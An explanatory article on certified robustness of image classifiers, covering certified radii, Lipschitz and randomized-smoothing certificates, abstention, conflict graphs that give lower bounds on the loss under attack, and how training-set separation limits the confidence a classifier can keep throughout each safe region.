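# Certified robustness radii and model confidence on the same training points

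## Certified radii, confidence and abstention defined

A certified defence pairs a classifier with a procedure that proves, for a given input, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Researchers developed such defences in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that neural networks and several other kinds of model consistently misclassify such inputs with high confidence.

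A classifier might be required to answer "cat" everywhere in a ball of radius r around a training image labelled "cat", and "dog" everywhere in a ball of the same radius around one labelled "dog". It might also be required to give the right label a high probability at both images. Whether one classifier can meet these requirements for this pair, and for every other pair in the training set, depends on how far apart the images are, how steeply the classifier's output can change between them, and what "high probability" means.

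### Classifiers, scores and confidence

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. A neural network usually computes a real number for each class, called the class score or logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the softmax probability of the class that the network picks. Here the word also covers the probability of any other class at one input, since the relevant probability at a training point is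 that of the true label. With two classes, confidence in the picked class depends only on the margin m and equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. The formula does not ensure that answers given with confidence 0.88 are right 88% of the time.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which at one training point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The loss is 0.17 for a probability of 0.84, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so the loss never reaches zero. Even after the network labels every training point correctly, wider margins continue to lower the loss by making its predictions more confident.

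### Distance and robustness at a point

A perturbation δ is the difference between a changed input and the original. Its size depends on the choice of distance, and the literature mostly uses two. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give both as members of one family of norms. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two distances, so a radius means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. For example, if every pixel in a 28 × 28 image with values between 0 and 1 changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 but the ℓ2 distance is 2.8.

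A classifier is robust at x with radius r if it gives the same answer at every input within distance r of x as it does at x. The safe region of a training point is the ball of radius r around it, in which the answer must stay the same. Confidence can still vary inside that ball, so we also define the worst-case confidence q as the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true label anywhere in the safe region. For example, a network may give the true label a probability of 0.99 at the training point but barely more than the runner-up's at the edge of the ball.

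*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robustness and proof of robustness are logically independent. Heavy data augmentation may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, but if that distance is tiny, the proof only confirms that the classifier is fragile.

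A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust around a point. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a small network that seemed robust around an image of a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.1 that changed the network's prediction. An exhaustive search found a perturbation of that size that made the network label the image "two".

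Adversarial training fits a network to the worst perturbations that an attack can find around each training point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated it as a min–max problem. It often makes networks harder to fool, but it does not prove that they are robust, since the attack may miss the true worst case.

A robustness certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but has poor accuracy. They add that an adversarial example can itself have a certified radius, in which case the certificate guarantees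 the attacker's label within that radius. At a training point, this problem mostly disappears because one can compare the certified class with the recorded label, which a deployed system does not have.

### Three ways of certifying a radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, call a certified radius sound if the classifier gives the same answer for every input within it, and complete if every larger radius would include an input with a different answer. A certified radius need not be complete, and most practical methods for neural networks return a sound radius that may be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the method could not prove a larger radius.

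One family of methods relies on the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose that the input moves an ℓ2 distance d. The vector of scores then moves by at most L·d. The margin shrinks fastest if the leading score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L·d/√2 each, for a total loss of √2·L·d. The answer cannot change until the margin is used up, which gives the radius

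r = margin / (√2·L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this bound for the scores before softmax and used it to train networks with larger certified regions. For ℓ∞ distances, the divisor becomes 2·L, with L measured in the same norm.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the ℓ2 formula on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. A network built to have L = 1 has a margin of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but its answer changes within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must exceed 100. Softmax applied directly to these scores would give the ordinary network a confidence above 99.9% and the certified network at most 58%. Rescaling the scores would change both percentages without moving either decision boundary, so high confidence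 at a point is not by itself evidence of a large radius.

The formula needs a guaranteed upper bound on L. The product of the individual layers' Lipschitz constants provides one, but it tends to overestimate L. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that in a network trained without any control on L, their computed bound was about 40 times the true constant, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Many later designs avoid much of this loss by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Certification then takes one ordinary evaluation of the network.

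Randomized smoothing takes a different route and needs no knowledge of the network's interior. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with an existing "base" classifier, and returns the majority answer. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier picks the leading class on a noisy copy, and p_B the corresponding probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

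r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers consistent with the observed p_A, which is the one that loses votes fastest as the input moves. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. After a shift of length d, its leading class still wins a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the votes, which stays above one half as long as d is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). A larger radius cannot be proved from the vote probabilities alone.

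The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, and not to the base classifier. The prediction on each noisy copy counts as one whole vote however narrow its margin, so a vote share of 0.9 is not the same as a softmax confidence of 0.9.

The vote probabilities are never known exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that does not hold, and it abstains, giving no prediction, when the vote is too close. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ for this error rate, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

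Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, usually for ℓ∞ distances. It starts from lower and upper bounds on each pixel, x − r and x + r. In a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the midpoints μ of these intervals become Wμ + b, and their half-widths are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), can be applied directly to both bounds. The proof succeeds if, at the last layer, the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. Unlike the two formulas above, this procedure takes r as given and either proves robustness within it or fails to.

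A point can fail certification even when it has no adversarial example, because interval bounds can be too loose. Athavale and colleagues illustrate a related method with a small network that adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval bounds allow an output of up to 3. The true maximum is 2. The output cannot reach 3 because the first term peaks only when both inputs equal 1, where the second term is 0. Such errors accumulate over many layers. Gowal and colleagues found that when the training loss includes the interval bounds, the network adapts until the bounds become fairly tight. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

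All three approaches rely on theorems about real numbers, but computers round. Jin and colleagues exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside computed radii, with success rates of up to 15% on a neural network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs were exploitably unsound in some circumstances. One cause is a common algorithm for estimating L, which approaches the true value from below and so makes the radius too large if it stops early. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and formally verified it. These implementation faults don't invalidate the theorems, but a published "certified" figure is reliable only if the program that computed it is sound.

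### Three promises

"Certified with radius r" can refer to three different guarantees, and arguments about whether certified defences must reject some inputs often depend on which one is meant.

The narrowest requirement is a certified radius r at every training point. The developer has a finite list of labeled points and can run the proof on each. Whether all the points can have this radius depends first on the separation D, the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, because the model can't give two labels to an input where their safe regions overlap. The certificates guarantee nothing about a new input unless it falls inside a safe region. If r is 0.5 and a new image lies 0.4 from a training image of a cat, the new image is sure to be labeled "cat", but the training certificate guarantees that the label will hold only for changes of up to 0.1 to the new image.

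Guaranteeing a radius at every input the system will meet is a much stronger claim. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) points out that nobody can run proofs in advance on inputs they don't yet have, and that certifying each input on arrival is too slow for most practical systems. This delay is a problem for slow verification methods but hardly for a Lipschitz bound, which can certify an input quickly. But even a fast certificate only shows whether an input has the required radius and does not ensure that it does.

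*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) points out that if a classifier predicts more than one class, it cannot be robust at every possible input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. The paper therefore defines global robustness with an extra output, ⊥, by which the classifier declines to name a class. Two inputs within distance ε of each other must never receive different class labels, though either may receive ⊥. Whether real inputs fall near the boundary is an empirical question.

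Athavale and colleagues relax the demand differently, by requiring two nearby inputs to receive the same label only if the network is highly confident at both. Even this is hard to prove, because the proof must cover all pairs of nearby inputs at once. Their tool handles networks with a layer of 500 ReLU units, or six layers of 50, while the previous method handled at most 15 units in total.

The remaining guarantee is only that no perturbation will produce a wrong label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, formalizes this by requiring the classifier to label the original input correctly and, at every input within distance ε, to either return the correct label or abstain (⊥). The condition on the original input rules out a classifier that avoids errors by rejecting everything. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving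 Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, train networks with certificates of this kind, using several reject outputs instead of one.

A certificate that no wrong label appears within ε does not give the original label a certified radius of ε. A certified radius requires the label to stay the same, whereas this certificate still holds if an attacker shifts a cat image slightly and changes the answer from "cat" to ⊥ (abstention). That may be tolerable for a system that can pass the image to a person, but a vehicle that must act within a second would be left without an answer.

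### Abstention, certified accuracy and coverage

A classifier abstains when it returns ⊥. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces the framework for classifiers that may abstain to work by Chow in 1957, before the study of adversarial examples began. In that framework, a selective classifier has a function h that proposes a label and a function g that accepts or rejects it. g can use any rule, such as a threshold on confidence. A certified defence can instead accept only inputs for which its proof succeeds. The two rules may disagree, as the ResNet-56 example suggests. A threshold of 99% confidence would accept that photograph, but a required radius of 0.1 would reject it.

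Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) pairs it with selective risk, the average loss on accepted inputs. Raising the acceptance threshold usually lowers both selective risk and coverage, so an error rate on accepted inputs is hard to interpret without the coverage.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 test images and abstains on 100. It labels 870 of the 900 accepted images correctly, and 600 of those 870 have a certified radius of at least r. Coverage is 90%, accuracy on accepted images is 96.7%, and certified accuracy is 60%. If the classifier abstained whenever the certified radius was below r, its coverage would drop to 60% plus the share of images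 it labels incorrectly with a certified radius of at least r.

Researchers normally report certified accuracy on test images to estimate performance on new data. They can also compute it on the training set to test the opening question of whether certified accuracy at one fixed radius can reach 100% on the training points while the network also gives each true label a high probability.

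## When the safe regions of differently labelled points overlap

If the safe regions of two differently labelled points overlap, no classifier can be correct throughout both. The overlap depends only on the training points, their labels and the radius, so a larger network or a better proof method cannot remove it.

### The exact condition

Each safe region is a closed ball of radius r, so it includes the inputs at distance exactly r. The safe regions of two training points u and v with different labels overlap exactly when the points are at most 2r apart. If the points are that close, their midpoint is within r of each and so lies in both regions. Conversely, if some input z lies in both regions, then u and v are each within r of z, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2r apart. This holds for every norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For images, the midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average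 of the two pictures.

Overlap limits confidence as well as labels. Let q_u and q_v be the worst-case confidences at the two points, and let z again be an input in both regions. At z, the classifier gives u's label a probability of at least q_u and v's label a probability of at least q_v. The probabilities of two different classes at one input cannot add up to more than 1, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

If the classifier gives u's label at least 0.9 throughout u's safe region, it must give v's label at most 0.1 wherever that region overlaps v's. The inequality does not limit confidence at the training points themselves. A classifier could give the true label 0.99 at both u and v and give each of the two labels 0.5 at the midpoint, provided its output can change quickly enough in between. The condition is weaker for a classifier that may return ⊥ in the overlap, since it need not name either class there.

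A nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training point. If the separation D exceeds 2r, this rule is correct throughout every safe region. Suppose an input z is within r of a training point u. Every training point with a different label is at least D from u, so it is at least D − r from z, which is more than r. The closest training point to z must therefore have u's label. For example, if D is 1 and r is 0.4, an input in a cat's safe region is at most 0.4 from that cat and at least 0.6 from every dog.

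The rule also guarantees that its answer at a training point u stays the same until the input has moved half the distance from u to the nearest differently labelled point, because moving an input changes its distance to any training point by at most the amount moved. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) state this property of nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, using half the smallest between-class distance, D, as the common radius. If the rule gives its chosen class a probability of 1, the worst-case confidence is 1 at every training point. A classifier can therefore have a certified radius r and complete confidence at every training point exactly when D > 2r.

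*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves a version with smoother scores. The score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At a training point, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Within a distance r, each score can change by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the true one. If the members of each class are just the training points, this classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues require a separation of at least 2r, which allows a tie where two regions touch, so with closed balls the separation must be strictly greater than 2r.

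This proof shows only that a suitable classifier exists. The nearest-neighbour rule has to store the whole training set, and it may do badly on new images.

### Conflicts as a graph

When D is 2r or less, no classifier can label every training point correctly throughout its safe region. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) worked out the smallest possible loss for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. They represent each training point as a vertex of a graph, with a weight p_v equal to its share of the data. An edge joins two points if they have different labels and their safe regions overlap. With two classes, this conflict graph is bipartite, meaning every edge runs from one class to the other.

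Each point v has an unknown worst-case confidence q_v between 0 and 1, and each edge between points u and v requires q_u + q_v ≤ 1. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that there are no other restrictions, meaning that for any values that satisfy these inequalities, some classifier achieves at least those confidences.

Their proof builds a classifier for two classes, A and B. At any input z, the classifier gives class A a probability equal to the largest q among the A points whose safe regions contain z, or 0 if there are none, and gives class B the remainder. Class A therefore gets at least each A point's q throughout that point's region. If z is in the region of a B point v but in no A region, class B gets a probability of 1. If z is also in an A region, class A gets q_u for some A point u whose region overlaps v's. Class B then gets 1 − q_u, which is at least q_v because an edge joins u and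 v.

The search for the best classifier thus reduces to a search over one number per training point. The worst-case cross-entropy loss at v is −ln q_v, so the smallest possible average loss is the solution of

minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every point and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge.

This is a convex program because the objective curves upwards and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is a global one. The resulting quantity is graph entropy, which János Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem in information theory.

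For the smallest possible error rate, the constraints stay the same and the objective becomes linear:

maximise Σ p_v q_v.

The minimum error is 1 minus this maximum. Here the error at v is 1 − q_v, the chance that a classifier drawing its label at random from its own probabilities mislabels the worst input in v's region.

A dataset of two conflicting points with equal weight shows how the objectives differ. The average loss is lowest when q_u and q_v are both 1/2, which gives ln 2 = 0.693, the same as ignoring the input and giving each class a probability of one half. Favouring one point raises the average loss, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. The error rate is 1/2 for every split that adds up to 1, including the split that fully protects one point and leaves the other unprotected.

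Next, let one point u conflict with two points v and w of the other class, each with a weight of 1/3. By symmetry, v and w get the same value, 1 − q_u. The loss is then −(ln q_u + 2 ln(1 − q_u))/3, which is lowest at q_u = 1/3. The confidences at u, v and w are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the loss is 0.637. The error-minimizing classifier instead sets q_u to 0 and the other two to 1, for an error of 1/3. Its cross-entropy loss is infinite because q_u is 0. With q_u at 0.01, the loss is still 1.54. Training on cross-entropy therefore strongly favours intermediate confidences at conflicting points, and the network's worst-case confidence falls at the points it gets right as well as at the one it gets wrong.

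General-purpose solvers are slow on graphs with thousands of points, so Bhagoji and colleagues wrote their own algorithm. It starts by assigning each point a confidence equal to its class's share of the total weight, which is already correct in the three-point example. It then solves a linear program that either confirms these values or splits the points into two groups. If it splits them, it repeats the process on each group. If the example had a fourth point that belonged to u's class and conflicted with nothing, the starting confidence would be 1/2 for all four points. The algorithm would split off the new point, give it a confidence of 1, and return 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 for the others. On image data, it ran up to 3,000 times faster than a standard solver.

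With two classes, the linear program always has a best solution in which every q is 0 or 1, so minimizing the error means choosing which points to count as errors. With equal weights, the best choice is the smallest set that contains at least one endpoint of every edge. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had computed this minimum by matching. If conflicting points are paired so that no point belongs to two pairs, each pair must contain at least one error. By a classical theorem on bipartite graphs, the largest possible number of pairs equals the smallest possible number of errors.

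Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) independently developed the same graph in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* and used it as a defence. Their method, adversarial pruning, deletes the fewest training points needed to remove all conflicts, then fits a nearest-neighbour classifier, decision tree or random forest to the rest. The classifier therefore no longer has to be right at the deleted points.

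### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the safe regions of three or more differently labelled points can overlap at one input. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023), Dai, Ding and colleagues replace the graph with a hypergraph, in which an edge can join more than two points. Points form a hyperedge if their labels all differ and their safe regions share at least one input. At that input the class probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-case confidences of the points in the hyperedge add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues proved that these inequalities are again the only restrictions, and that a linear program again gives the minimum error.

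Three-way overlaps matter because three safe regions can overlap in pairs without all sharing an input. Suppose three points from three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, with distance measured in ℓ2. Each pair of safe regions overlaps once r reaches 0.5, but all three share an input only once r reaches 0.577, the distance from the corners to the centre. At r = 0.55, the three confidences can all be 1/2 if the classifier gives the two relevant classes 1/2 each wherever two regions overlap, and the minimum error with equal weights is 1/2. At r = 0.6, the confidences can add up to at most 1, so the minimum error rises to 2/3 and the minimum cross-entropy rises from ln 2 (0.69) to ln 3 (1.10).

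Under the ℓ∞ norm, safe regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so if every pair of them overlaps, some input lies in all of them.

The error of 1/2 at r = 0.55 also assumes that the classifier can choose its answer at random. A classifier that returns one fixed label at each input can protect only one of the three points, because every pair conflicts, so its error is 2/3 with or without the three-way overlap. A certified radius applies to a fixed label, so the 2/3 error is the relevant limit on certified accuracy. Random answers can reduce the error only when there are three or more classes. With that many classes, computing the best fixed-label classifier also becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For the pruning problem, Yang and colleagues note that a simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

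Whether every point can be fitted, making the minimum loss zero, still depends only on whether D exceeds 2r, however many classes there are. A three-way overlap always contains three conflicting pairs, so if no pair conflicts, no larger set does either. Larger overlaps affect only how high the minimum loss is once conflicts exist.

### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image in four data sets to the nearest training image with a different label. The data sets include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of a large collection of photographs. The table compares the smallest distance in each data set with the radius researchers typically used. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

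| Data set | Separation D | Radius must be below (D/2) | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, without three images | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet, without a few images | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Apart from the few excluded images, a classifier could be correct throughout every safe region at the typical radius. The margin is smallest for SVHN, where the largest radius that allows this is about 1.5 times the radius in use. Yang and colleagues took these measurements as evidence that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in such image data, although researchers had suggested that the conflict was inevitable.

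Another of their experiments shows that the condition is weaker than it may seem. They assigned labels at random, measured the separations again, and still found 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.231 for MNIST. Half of each figure exceeds the typical radius for that data set, so a nearest-neighbour rule could memorize even these meaningless labels and keep them constant throughout every safe region. Separation at the radii in use therefore shows that a robust fit to the training points exists, but not that there is anything to learn from them.

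A gap between training points also doesn't imply a gap between the classes they came from. Bhagoji and colleagues drew samples from two bell-shaped distributions in 100 dimensions. Because the distributions overlap, no classifier can be perfect on new data, even without an attacker. At small radii, the sampled points had no conflicts and the minimum loss on them was zero. Points in high dimensions tend to lie far apart even when their distributions overlap. In two dimensions, the minimum loss on the sample was close to the minimum on the full distributions.

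The ℓ∞ radius also has an absolute ceiling of r = 0.5, where a uniform grey image lies in the safe region of every possible image. At that radius, the minimum error is 1/2 with two equally common classes, as Bhagoji and colleagues reported in 2019, and 9/10 with ten. At smaller radii, they found that the minimum error for telling threes from sevens in MNIST was almost always zero. For cats and horses, the CIFAR-10 classes numbered three and seven, it stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2. This is nearly twice the limit of 0.106 for all ten classes, because the limit depends on the closest pair of images with different labels, and the full training set contains more such pairs.

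The 2021 calculations in ℓ2 used the same pairs of classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the minimum cross-entropy was zero up to a radius of about 3 for MNIST and about 4 for CIFAR-10. Each threshold applies to only one pair of classes, and the minimum loss grew as the researchers added images.

A harder set of digits has conflicts at smaller radii. For ones, fours and sevens in the MNIST training set, Dai and colleagues computed a minimum error of 0.45% at radius 2, 2.6% at 2.5, 11% at 3 and 26% at 3.5. An error above zero at radius 2 implies that at least two images with different labels lie within a distance of 4 of each other, so no classifier can have both a certified ℓ2 radius of 2 and the right label at every MNIST training point. Ones are especially exposed because the nearest image of another digit is on average only 4.3 away, compared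 with 7.1 for zeros. In CIFAR-10, the class averages range from 8.2 to 10.9.

The full ten-class problem was too large for Dai and colleagues to solve exactly, so they bounded the minimum error from both sides. For a lower bound, they kept only the constraints from overlaps of two, three or four regions, since dropping constraints cannot raise the minimum error. For an upper bound, they used a guarantee on the size of a set of points with no conflicts to estimate how many training points a fixed-label classifier could protect. The bounds nearly met at small radii, but the upper bound rose sharply from a radius of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, so the exact minimum is less certain beyond those radii.

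Higher-order overlaps mattered little in these data. At radius 3 in CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues counted about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way overlaps, but adding them left the lower bound unchanged. A three-way overlap adds a restriction only if the solution based on pairs gives its three points a total confidence above 1. A solution that assigns zero confidence to two of the three points, for instance, already satisfies the restriction. In their three-class problems, three-way overlaps visibly raised the minimum error only after it had passed 0.4. Computing the pairwise bound for CIFAR-10 at radius 4 took about three minutes. Adding three-way overlaps took almost three hours, and the calculation with four-way overlaps did not finish within a day.

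### Duplicate and mislabelled images

If the same image appears twice with different labels, the separation is zero. Even with r = 0, the confidences in the two labels cannot add up to more than 1, so no classifier can fit both copies. Yang and colleagues found one such image in SVHN, labelled both 1 and 5, and three in Restricted ImageNet, each labelled both cat and dog.

A mislabelled image that closely resembles a correctly labelled one causes a milder version of the problem. The distance between them is positive, so some radius works in principle, but it may be too small to be useful. SVHN also contains such a pair, in which one image of a five is labelled "one". Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 training images (two copies of the duplicate and one mislabelled image) to reach the separation of 0.094 in the table. For Restricted ImageNet, they excluded the three duplicated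 pairs and two other very noisy images.

A pair of identical images with different labels barely affects average performance. In SVHN, one such pair adds one unavoidable error among 73,257 training images, or about 0.001%, and raises the minimum cross-entropy by about 0.00002. But it makes 100% certified accuracy on the training set impossible at any radius, even though 99.99% may be easily achievable. The practical remedy is to correct the labels or delete a copy, because neither a smaller radius nor a better classifier can resolve the contradiction.

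### The gap to trained networks from 2019 to 2023

Most networks of the time had losses well above the minimum. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues applied adversarial training to the two-class tasks in ℓ2. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 data allow a perfect fit up to a radius of about 4.

Two years later, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. Its worst-case training loss, as estimated by their attacks, fell to zero. Its accuracy under attack on test images was just above 50%, so most of the shortfall at that radius came from poor generalization. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they used a radius of 5.0, at which conflicts make zero loss impossible. The minimum possible loss was 0.401, and the network reached 0.451. Training it on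 targets derived from the optimal confidences, instead of on labels with full certainty, lowered its loss to 0.419.

Dai and colleagues found much larger gaps with three classes. They trained a large network on images of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10 with a variant of adversarial training. At a radius where the minimum error was close to 0, the network's error on the training images was about 0.6, only slightly below the 0.67 it would get by always giving the same answer. Larger networks improved the fit at radius 1 but generally not at larger radii. The fit also did not improve when they deleted the images that even the optimal classifier could not fully protect. At radius 3, the error over the whole training set was 0.64 with the deletion and 0.57 without it.

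They also compared the minimum with the best certified models on a public leaderboard. Those models had certified errors of 27% at radius 1.52 and 44% at radius 2 on MNIST, and 60% at radius 1 and 80% at radius 2 on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues give the minimum as 0 in all four cases, but for MNIST at radius 2 this can be only approximately right because of the conflicts among ones, fours and sevens. More seriously, the leaderboard scored the models on test images, whereas the minimum comes from the training images. The comparison therefore mixes failure to fit the training points, failure to generalize and looseness in the proofs.

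These results describe earlier networks, and later ones fit their training sets robustly at some of the radii in use. Yang and colleagues found an early sign of this for ℓ∞ in 2020. They trained networks on the test images as well, to see whether standard architectures could represent a classifier that was both robust and accurate. At a radius of 0.031, the CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack, though they did not prove that a stronger attack would fail.

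## How high confidence can be at a given distance from another class

When the separation D exceeds 2r, a nearest-neighbour rule can be correct with complete confidence throughout every safe region, but its output jumps at the boundary between classes. If a network's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant L, its confidence must change gradually between safe regions of different classes, so the gap between those regions limits how confident the network can be at their edges.

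### Margins and distance

For two classes A and B, g(x) is class A's score minus class B's. The classifier picks A where g is positive and B where g is negative, and the margin is the absolute value of g. In this section, L is the Lipschitz constant of g, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L, without the factor √2 that applies when L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores.

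Let u be a training point of class A and v one of class B, a distance D apart, and suppose the classifier labels both correctly. Their margins are g(u) and −g(v), so

m_u + m_v = g(u) − g(v) ≤ L·D.

Dividing by L shows that the two certified radii add up to at most D. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proved that the true distances from two such points to the decision boundary also add up to at most D. The straight line from u to v must cross the boundary, so a better proof method cannot raise the total above D.

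Now suppose the margin must be at least m throughout both safe regions. Move a distance r from u straight towards v, and a distance r from v straight towards u. The two inputs reached this way are D − 2r apart. Since g is at least m at the first and at most −m at the second,

2m ≤ L(D − 2r).

With two classes, a margin of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the worst-case confidence q that both points can share is at most 1/(1 + e^(−L(D − 2r)/2)). If D is 1 and r is 0.4, the gap between the regions is 0.2 and m can be at most 0.1·L. This limits q to 0.525, just above chance, when L = 1, and to 0.993 when L = 50. The table gives the limits for D = 1 at three radii, where r = 0 refers to the training points.

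| L | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 50 | above 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.622 |

The two points can also have different worst-case confidences, in which case

ln(q_u/(1 − q_u)) + ln(q_v/(1 − q_v)) ≤ L(D − 2r).

If L = 10, r = 0.4 and the worst-case confidence at u is 0.9, then the worst-case confidence at v is at most 0.45, so v does not keep its label throughout its region. When the two regions just touch, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality reduces to q_u + q_v ≤ 1, which is also the limit for overlapping regions.

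Adding more training points does not lower the cap unless it reduces D. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest training point of each class, and let g(x) = (L/2)(d_B(x) − d_A(x)). Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit moved, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most L. In the safe region of an A point, d_A is at most r and d_B is at least D − r, so g is at least L(D − 2r)/2. In the safe region of a B point, g is at most −L(D − 2r)/2, so this score reaches the cap in every safe region at once. With more than two classes, the cap still applies to the scores of u's and v's classes, but it may not be attainable because the other classes also have some of the probability.

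Solving the inequality for L shows that a target confidence q needs an L of at least 2·ln(q/(1 − q))/(D − 2r). For real images, Yang and colleagues give ℓ∞ separations D of 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for SVHN. At the usual radius of r = 0.031, a worst-case confidence of 0.99 therefore needs L to be at least 61 for CIFAR-10 and at least 287 for SVHN. With L = 1, the worst-case confidence for CIFAR-10 is at most 0.519.

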